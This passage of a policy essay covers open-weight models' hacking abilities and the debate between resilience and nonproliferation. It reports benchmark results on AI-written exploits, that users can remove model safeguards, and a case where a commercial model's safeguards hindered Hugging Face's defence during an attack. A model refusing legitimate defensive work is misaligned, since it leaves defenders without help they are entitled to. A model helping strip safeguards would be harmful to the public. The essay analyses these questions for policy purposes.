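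GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of the leading American models in Z.ai's comparison. In this benchmark, a model receives a description of a known software flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. Epoch considers the test essentially saturated because the best models already score about as high as the test's own faults allow, so near-equal scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

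The models differ more clearly on two harder benchmarks. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives a model the description of a real flaw, which the model must use to run code of its own choosing, with the usual protections switched off. Within two hours, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Z.ai reports 105 for GLM-5.3 and 29 for GLM-5.2. Even with six hours, GLM-5.3 reached only 130. Z.ai used 869 tasks instead of the original 898, but this makes little difference, as the two-hour success rates are about 12% for GLM-5.3 and 17% for Mythos Preview. The comparison is approximate because Z.ai also adjusted the time limits for each model's speed.

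*ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and this time the protections stay on. Models earn credit for each of 16 steps towards full control. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the flaws. GLM-5.3 completed an average of 54.4% of the steps, while the later Mythos 5 completed 78.0%, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Z.ai produced the GLM-5.3 scores on both benchmarks itself. Its ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.3 combines the best results from three attempts at each flaw and doesn't show how often the model reached the top level. Z.ai's figures for rivals do look fair, because the leading American models averaged a similar 76.2% when the British and American institutes used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, as The Decoder reported.

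GLM-5.3 succeeded about two-thirds as often as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and came fairly close to GPT-5.5, which was then four months old. These results count against Lambert if his threshold is matching Mythos Preview. He has a better case if the threshold is being able to produce exploits for widely used software, since GLM-5.3 made working exploits for Firefox in a later Epoch AI experiment.

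The models' ability to find flaws is harder to compare, because the best models had saturated every public benchmark for this skill that Epoch knew of. According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, which had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average. About 98% of the flaws were still under embargo around the time of the announcement, and the weights were due to be released two weeks later.

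If GLM-5.3 falls short of Mythos Preview, the buffer did not end in August. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in security tests. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level in November 2026. Open models would reach it in May 2027 if they stayed six months behind, and the buffer would last 13 months. A defender who needs a year would finish in time, and one who needs two years would be exposed for 11 months instead of 19.3.

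This projection is very rough. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the lead runs from 3 to 13 months. That uncertainty alone means the buffer could be anywhere from 9 to 19 months. GLM-5.3 also improved much faster than the old trend, and newer open models may have improved further. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash far outscored Kimi K3 in Moonshot AI's unpublished exploit test.

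### The AISLE and Vidoc replications

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, two security companies argued that the buffer had hardly existed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes their experiments from April 2026. AISLE, which runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws, gave smaller and older models the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found the flaws Anthropic showcased. All eight models it tested recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and gave a plausible account of how to exploit it. One of them was the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

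Results were uneven for a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The larger gpt-oss worked out the whole published attack in one run and proposed a fix nearly identical to the real one. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw, declared the OpenBSD code safe.

Vidoc Security searched for software flaws using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding tool. Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both found a flaw in how the software library Botan checks certificates, at less than $30 per file scanned. Both models are closed, so the results suggest that Mythos Preview was less unusual among closed models than Anthropic implied, but they provide no evidence that a model anyone could download had the same abilities.

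AISLE's result concerns open models, but its test left out the most laborious part of the job, which is finding the vulnerable function among the many thousands in a large program, nearly all of them harmless. AISLE chose the right function for the model, and its question about security hinted that there might be something to find. A model that labeled every function dangerous would pass such a test.

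AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later tested the models for false alarms by showing them the repaired FreeBSD code. Only the larger gpt-oss reliably recognised it as safe, though Qwen3 32B did so some of the time. The smaller gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported nonexistent flaws in every run. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten but also half of the others. Someone would then have to check about 5,000 flagged functions, and only about one in 500 of them would have a real flaw.

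A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which is partly why skill at writing exploits also helps in finding flaws. Writing an exploit is harder than describing one, because the code has to run and every step has to succeed. Mythos Preview had to fit its FreeBSD attack into much less space than the attack seemed to need. The smaller models suggested other plausible ways around the problem, but these would still have to be built and tested.

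Fort concluded that the system around the model, which selects code and checks results, matters more than the model, and that many cheap models can find more flaws than a single highly capable one. His company sells such a system, but Epoch AI also thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. The buffer may therefore have been very short for finding flaws, at least for people who could build the surrounding system, but it was longer for exploiting them.

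### What running costs add to the delay

A model must fit into the memory of the processors that run it, and the amount of memory is easy to estimate from the number of parameters. At two bytes each, 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, take up

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 5.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 5.6 \text{ TB}$$

Holding the model's weights would take 175 high-end gaming cards with about 32 GB of memory each, or 30 data-centre processors with 192 GB each. Serving users takes extra memory. If each parameter is stored less precisely, in half a byte, the model needs 1.4 TB and just fits on a server with eight of those data-centre processors, usually with some loss of quality.

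GLM-5.3 is considerably smaller, with 753 billion parameters that take up about 1.5 TB at two bytes each or 0.75 TB at one byte each. That is still too large for an ordinary home computer, but a criminal group can rent a suitable server by the hour.

These models are also cheap to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants to avoid a host's logs has to rent or buy whole machines and may pay much more per run, particularly if the machines are sometimes idle.

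Running costs add little to the delay for an organised group but more for a person working alone at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This finding is about general performance, so small models may take longer to catch up on long attacks, where even the large open models in AISI's tests were further behind than on short tasks.

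## The case for building defence into society and its critics

Because restricted capabilities have become public so quickly, several researchers conclude that people need protection that doesn't depend on the model at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some developers will publish models capable enough to help with serious attacks.
2. Users can remove the safeguards in these models.
3. One release makes a model available to everyone, and nobody can take it back.

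If all this is true, some attackers will have an unrestricted model, so society needs defences that work even against them.

The most certain premise is that a release is permanent, because developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The evidence that users can remove safeguards is almost as strong for refusal training, but weaker for thorough data filtering. The premise that dangerous models will become public is a forecast. It has held up well for hacking so far, but it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, which could stop publishing their models. If they did, other developers would probably still catch up as costs fell, but more slowly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3.

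The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add an argument that would hold even if nobody could tamper with a model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a phishing attack consists of harmless-looking tasks, such as reading social media profiles and writing a persuasive email. The purpose is visible only in the attacker's own program, which combines these tasks. A model that refused each of these tasks would be useless to a marketing department.

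These arguments show that society needs defences outside the model, but not that such defences would be good enough or ready in time. Most of the criticism concerns these two points.

### From a new capability to a harmful result

Bernardi and four co-authors distinguish two ways of reducing harm from AI. One is to change which capabilities exist or who has them. The other, societal adaptation, is to reduce the harm expected from a given capability at a given degree of spread. They compare the two to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also build flood defences because some warming will happen anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

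Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps, and people can intervene before each one. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes deceptive messages aimed at particular people.

| Step | What happens in the example | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | The company trains the model to refuse suspicious requests |
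| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | The company offers it only through a monitored service |
| Use | The criminal automates messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: the manufacturer makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: staff training, warnings about suspicious emails, and a rule that opening sensitive files takes a colleague's approval |
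| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: the manufacturer has planted misleading documents among the real ones |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do little more about the first two steps. Adaptation covers the other three.

Avoidance can make misuse harder, as in the table, or riskier for the person attempting it. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as avoidance because it discourages people from trying, even though a prison sentence comes after the crime. Remedies vary more. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account by one of the co-authors, suggests insurance or compensation for an ordinary financial scam. Insurance can save a victim from ruin, but it spreads the loss among policyholders, whereas a backup that lets a firm reopen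 the next day reduces the loss.

The same scheme applies to attacks on power grids and hospitals. Governments can agree to prosecute attackers across borders, operators can share warnings and repair flaws, and hospitals can keep backup generators. Engineers can also practise restarting a grid before an emergency.

AI Resilience cites road safety as evidence that societies can adapt. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks partly to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving. This is encouraging, but the improvement took decades, and criminals, unlike icy roads, change their tactics in response to new defences.

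Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well their suggested measures work. Their framework helps people look for places to intervene, but each measure still needs evidence that it works.

### The cycle of adaptation

Society has to keep adapting because new models bring new capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a three-step cycle and define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating it.

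1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

Information for the first step can come from records of large training runs, pre-release tests, usage data and incident reports. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on a forecast when they funded work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widely available. Developers of open-weight models have little usage data, so tests and incident reports matter more, although investigators may struggle to establish whether an attacker used AI.

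The second step may require a new invention, as the airbag was for cars. Researchers also have to ask what a measure costs and how much useful activity it prevents.

The third step is often the hardest. Even after the dangers of smoking were widely understood, governments took decades to act. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on poor communication, weak institutions and the difficulty of coordinating countries. They also worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them, and that some damage may be permanent.

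### A simple calculation of expected harm

A formula helps to show what each kind of measure does:

$$H = N \times p \times D$$

H is the expected annual harm, N the number of attempted attacks, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage from a successful attack. Avoidance mainly lowers N, defence lowers p and remedies lower D.

Suppose criminals send 1,000 spear-phishing messages a year to the firms in a small industry. Two per cent succeed, and each success costs the targeted firm $50,000. The firms then take three measures, one after another.

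| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Firms hide staff contact details | 800 | 2% | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| They also require a second proof of identity at login | 800 | 1% | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| They also keep backups and limit what each account can open | 800 | 1% | $30,000 | $240,000 |
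| Same measures, five times as many attempts | 4,000 | 1% | $30,000 | $1,200,000 |

None of these invented numbers is extreme, yet together the three measures prevent 76% of the harm. The last row shows what could happen if a free model made such messages much cheaper to write. The firms would then be worse off than before they took any of the measures, and would have to cut the chance of success to 0.2% to bring expected harm back down to $240,000.

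In reality the factors affect one another. Criminals who rarely succeed may give up, which also lowers N, or they may turn to firms with weaker protection. In that case, better protection at one firm partly shifts the losses to others.

### Why several layers can fail together

To reach a success rate of 0.2%, a firm would probably combine several defences. Say its email filter lets through 10% of the messages, an employee falls for 20% of the ones that arrive, and a colleague who must approve the request misses 10% of the false ones. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

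$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.002$$

or 0.2%. But a message good enough to get past the filter is probably also more convincing than average. The employee might fall for 60% of such messages, and the colleague, reading the same text, might miss half of those. The correct calculation uses the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have already failed:

$$0.10 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.03$$

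The attack now succeeds 3% of the time, 15 times as often as before. AI could cause this increase by writing better emails. A colleague who telephones the supposed sender would protect the firm better than one who rereads the email, because a phone call doesn't depend on how well the criminal writes.

Layers of defence can also share a fault across a whole society. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the worms of the 2000s, self-spreading programs that could hit many computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. If every hospital bought the same AI security tool, an attacker who found its blind spot could exploit it at all of them.

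### The argument for keeping dangerous models from attackers

Some researchers doubt that defence can keep up when many lives are at stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered virus could spread long before anybody had a vaccine. An attacker needs only one unrepaired software flaw, and water and power companies may leave flaws unrepaired for years because the system can't be interrupted or the software's maker has gone out of business.

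Their rule for sharing a technology depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it and how bad the harm could be. If defenders gain more, people should be free to spread it. If attackers gain more and could cause a catastrophe, states should restrict it. They consider the choice debatable when attackers gain more but the harm stays local. Applying the rule requires judging the offence-defence balance correctly, and researchers disagree about that balance, particularly for hacking.

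Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach nonproliferation to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and would stop chip smuggling. Companies would guard model weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They would not try to keep the weights from a superpower's spies, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. Companies would also check the identity of users who want access to dangerous capabilities, and governments would test the safeguards.

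The proposal most relevant to open-weight models is an international agreement never to publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist. It would build on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The agreement would be much narrower than a ban on all open weights, and it focuses on the field where a mistake could kill the most people.

The rest of the plan helps less once a model is public. Hendrycks and colleagues compare filters, refusal training, circuit breakers, monitoring and identity checks to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. An attacker has to get through all five to misuse a closed model, but all five can fail together once the weights are public. Chip controls can still limit who trains the next leading model, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips. Toner considers export controls useless against someone with eight processors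 in a basement.

### Using the buffer instead of trying to make restrictions last

Toner agrees with much of this diagnosis, including the danger that one AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she disagrees with trying to keep the capability from attackers indefinitely. Nuclear controls have worked partly because a bomb takes a lot of scarce material. Toner asks us to imagine that the amount needed kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She expects the same to happen to lasting AI controls, because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling.

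Toner proposes instead treating the end of the adaptation buffer as a deadline for preparing. She thinks companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting those capabilities earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices with biological tasks. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models' ability to help novices make known pathogens.

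She would use the time for much more than using AI to counter AI. Her examples include training for the people who run power and water systems, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, and stocks of protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

A common reply is that society can always use the newest closed models to defend against older public ones. Toner thinks this may help in some cases, but a better model does not protect a hospital until someone builds it into a product and installs that product.

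### Resilience as the main policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risks, and they reject nonproliferation as a general strategy. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and governments and rich companies can afford the training. In their view, restriction would also make more services depend on the same few models and share their flaws. A country that relied on restriction would have little other protection after a leak.

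They sort measures for resilience into four groups, three of which they think worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
- building up research and technical expertise in government
- developing early warning systems and defences, and protecting whistleblowers
- encouraging competition, including open model releases, and making AI widely available to defenders

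Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the last group of measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They still recommend these measures, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two answer the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They give three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification must be.

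Advocates of building defence into society use encryption as their main historical example. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the advocates acknowledge that terrorism with dynamite led to lasting growth in government surveillance, which the public accepted.

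Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading websites, and they think hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now. They regard export controls on chips as a fairly modest measure, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time. But they believe nonproliferation can gain at most a few months. The estimated delays for recent models are mostly consistent with that, though the delay for writing advanced exploits may be closer to a year.

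Narayanan and Kapoor's three signs do not separate the two strategies as clearly as their essay suggests. A law requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders would also burden companies that have done nothing wrong, to prevent an attack that may never come, yet they support better screening. The difference is presumably that screening stops few legitimate orders, while a ban on open weights would stop many legitimate uses. That is a good reason to prefer screening, but it makes the choice depend on weighing harms against benefits, so a dangerous enough model could make a ban the better option.

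### Defensive acceleration

Another way to strengthen society is to speed up the development of technologies that protect people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should build technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. He rejects faster development that ignores safety, because in a world that favours attackers someone may seize permanent power by promising protection. He also distrusts centralised protection, because a central authority can itself cause harm. He thinks a general slowdown would sacrifice enormous benefits and reward whoever cheated.

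He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket devices detect the new virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak, even if nobody knows who started it or which AI model helped.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that powerful AI may arrive before these defences exist. He therefore considered two ways to gain time. He would prefer to make people legally liable for damage, starting with users but including developers and companies that run models for others. He also suggested holding the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to secure its machines. If liability were not enough, governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial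 AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week.

Buterin calls both measures temporary, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. A chip pause would also do little about models that people can already run on ordinary computers.

It is also unclear who would keep choosing defence if offence paid better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the plan needs a culture that keeps rewarding defensive inventions for generations, but that in practice incentives tend to shape culture. Buterin partly recognises the problem and wants new ways to fund useful projects that can't support a business.

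### When one success would be a catastrophe

Expected harm can mislead if a single attack might kill millions of people. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten attempts and about 63% with 1,000. Halving the chance per attempt lowers the 63% only to about 39%. Defences that work well against fraud may therefore be far too weak against a pandemic.

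In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes this worry to its extreme. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments can't keep the method secret or remove the materials, and somebody will eventually use it.

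Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

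Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government. For particular dangers, he suggests more limited protection. A few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, for example, so that individuals would not need their own machines.

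Bostrom's argument seriously challenges the view that society can adapt to everything, but it doesn't show that open-weight models are a black ball. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each is an opportunity to intervene. Controlling an outbreak early can also make a successful attack much less deadly. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology becomes good and affordable enough.

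Nonproliferation has a similar weakness. It must prevent every release, theft and independent training of a dangerous model, because one failure can make the weights available to everyone. Someone who distrusts defence because it must always succeed should be equally wary of relying on nonproliferation alone. This argument supports using both defence and nonproliferation in biology, where a few more months without a public model could help a lot.

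### Too little time, unfair costs and surveillance

Adaptation may also take longer than the buffer. Toner admits that this could cause enormous damage, especially if several new threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public. Defenders can reduce the danger by starting with measures that don't require knowing the exact threat. For example, a hospital can test its backups and a health agency can buy masks before anyone has built a more dangerous model. Such measures won't help much with equipment that takes years to replace, so some organisations will remain exposed.

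Adaptation can also be unfair. An AI company may keep the profits from a release while hospitals and taxpayers pay to protect themselves from it. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but a critic would object that a company that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it. Part of the answer is that the public gets other benefits from its spending, since backups and clean air also help against ordinary criminals and natural diseases. Hendrycks and colleagues would also presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. That would give companies a reason to be careful before release, although a court may struggle to establish which model an anonymous attacker used, or to collect damages from a firm abroad. It would not settle who should pay for the defences.

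Protection can also turn into surveillance. Screening DNA orders means checking customers' identities, and a system that searches a network for intruders may also record what employees do. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave control at the lowest practical level, with users and the organisations that run AI systems rather than with governments or model developers. Buterin also suggests cryptographic methods that let people share health data without revealing whose it is. Governments can favour measures that need no personal information, such as air filters, backup generators and safer software, but these aren't enough on their own, because a DNA manufacturer needs to know who is ordering a dangerous sequence. The risk of surveillance gives little reason to prefer nonproliferation, though, because enforcing a lasting ban would mean monitoring more people as smaller computers became able to train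 and run dangerous models.

### Where restriction and resilience help or hinder each other

Restricting models and building resilience work well together when the restriction is temporary and defenders use the time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. A water company can learn what to expect from tests done before release, but a six-month delay is largely wasted if nobody tells the company why the delay matters. The rival camps agree on screening DNA orders. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as an example for AI companies to follow, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as a form of resilience.

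Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about who should have the strongest models. A programme that gives only selected organisations access to a model capable of hacking keeps it away from criminals, but may also exclude a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders in general to have powerful AI, and they see open releases as one way to provide it. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept less access if the alternative were a catastrophe.

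They also conflict over removing dangerous knowledge from models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as nonproliferation, which they expect to make society less resilient, with few exceptions. Their case is good in hacking, because a model that can't find software flaws can't help repair them. It is weaker in biology, where the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did not measurably reduce performance in other subjects, and a company could still give verified virologists an unfiltered model through a monitored service.

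The sharpest disagreement would be over a model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues would want an international ban on publishing its weights. Toner's approach would support a delay, but she would expect the capability to spread eventually. She would judge the delay by how much better laboratories and health agencies could stop an attack when the delay ended.

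## Whether open models help attackers or defenders more

Anyone can download a published model, so attackers and defenders get the same tool. Whether its release makes people safer depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. There is a good theoretical argument that better hacking tools eventually favour defenders, provided people install security updates, but it fails for biology. The attacks of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret, because several attackers combined open and closed models, and investigators often learnt the details only because an attacker was careless.

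### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. In one of their examples, a country can afford to wall off only half its border, so an invader goes through the gap. With twice the money, it can close the gap, which makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line left out the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion in the Second World War to take advantage of that gap.

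They found the same pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found but the people who could fix them have not. When neither side searches much, the two rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more searching by both sides helps the attacker. But because a program has a limited number of flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone once defenders have found most of them. More searching by both sides then helps the defender.

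The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued earlier that looking for flaws helps defenders little, because an attacker will seldom have found the same ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his argument holds when both sides search little but fails once they search a lot.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for this pattern. Two are that a defender can make any single weak point almost completely safe and, with enough resources, can do this for every weak point. They thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. In the long run, they expected defenders to win decisively if tools could find a large majority of a system's flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

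### A simple model of flaw discovery

Suppose a program has n flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender repairs everything it finds. With equal effort on both sides, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the number of flaws the attacker can still exploit reduces to

$$S = n \times p \times (1 - p)$$

The table applies this to a program with 1,000 flaws. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any real program.

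| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds | Still exploitable if everyone installs the fixes | Average per system if 30% of systems don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 325 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 90 | 333 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |

If everyone installs the fixes, exposure rises to 250 and then falls back to 90. The last column hardly falls at all. At p = 0.9, 90 flaws remain exploitable on the 70% of systems that install fixes, but all 900 flaws the attacker found still work on the others:

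$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 900 = 333$$

Even a tool that found every flaw would leave an average of 300. If at least half the systems never installed fixes, better tools would keep helping attackers up to p = 1. The benefit to defenders therefore depends heavily on the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines.

The same calculation can estimate the effect of publishing an AI model. Suppose a strong model raises the chance of finding each flaw from 0.5 to 0.9 for whoever has it, and everyone installs fixes. If only the defender has the model, 50 flaws stay exploitable (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). If only the attacker has it, 450 do, and if both have it, 90 do. Publication therefore raises the number from 50 to 90 for a software company that already had private access, and lowers it from 450 to 90 for a small charity whose attackers had the model first.

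The model leaves out several things. It ignores timing, although an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it before the defender acts. Programmers add new flaws with every update. Flaws also differ greatly in importance, and a single serious one may be enough for a break-in. Many attackers don't need an unknown flaw, because they can use a stolen password or trick an employee.

The two sides' discoveries may not be independent either. If the attacker and the defender each find 500 flaws and 400 of them are the same, only 100 stay exploitable instead of 250. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that automated tools would produce more overlap than people do, which would favour defenders. Several teams used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, in 2026, which is some evidence of such overlap. But according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Hackening*, one team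 had already heard that something was coming in PHP when it looked, so the tools may explain only part of the overlap.

The model also treats all defenders as a single group. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain free software may lack defensive tools or the staff to use them. These groups could end up worse off even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI.

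### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

After OpenAI held back the weights of its GPT-2 model in 2019, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when it is safer to publish dangerous knowledge than to keep it secret, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Some researchers had defended immediate publication with arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI.

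Publication helps attackers most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. It matters less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. This group includes most hospitals as well as small criminal gangs.

Defenders also gain little from knowledge they already had. Beyond that, their benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it spreads to everyone who needs it. These factors favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

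In some other fields, disclosure helps defenders less. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. Disclosure helps defenders even less in uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build shelters against nuclear weapons.

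Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing AI research was probably less beneficial for security than publishing software flaws. They were thinking mainly of AI that exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no patch can fix. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The argument for publishing software flaws applies better to a model that finds them, because they can be patched. But publishing such a model differs from publishing a flaw, because the software's maker gets no advance warning of what people will find with it.

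They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the weakness of judging each release only by its marginal risk.

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. If scientists discover that a certain change would make a virus more dangerous, somebody still has to invent a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to people one by one. For some viruses this may not work at all; there is still no vaccine against HIV. In the simple model, the factor (1 − p) represents the flaws that defenders have not repaired. If discovery doesn't lead to repair, that factor disappears and exposure just rises with p, from 100 to 500 to 900.

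Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but the conditions under which they expect a shift towards defence look hard to meet for such attacks. Defenders can't prepare a specific remedy for every possible pathogen, and the remedies they do prepare may not protect people completely. General measures such as masks and clean air work against many pathogens, but releasing a model with more knowledge of virology doesn't in itself improve them.

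### What each side gains from having the weights

Open models give defenders a cheap tool they can use often. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what Claude did, although Claude got further. A volunteer project that can't pay for one careful review by a leading model may be able to afford repeated checks by a weaker one.

Defenders who run open models on their own computers can also keep their work private, which is especially important when they have found flaws in their own code but haven't fixed them yet. The Internet Archive's founder, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that after attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws in October 2026, the Archive used Claude to write fixes for its older software and ran models on its own computers to simulate attacks on it.

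An open model that doesn't refuse is useful in an emergency, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first turned to a commercial model, whose safeguards hindered its work, and then to an open Chinese model, which helped it deal with the attack. A commentary published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites the case as evidence that AI defence can match AI offence if safeguards don't interfere. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng also argues that open models make cyber defence easier.

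One incident can't support CEPA's conclusion, because the lack of refusals also helps attackers. Companies could solve much of the problem of refusals by giving verified defenders access to less restricted closed models, though a victim that applies during an attack may not get access in time. An open model also has the advantage that no supplier can suspend the defender's account or retire the model.

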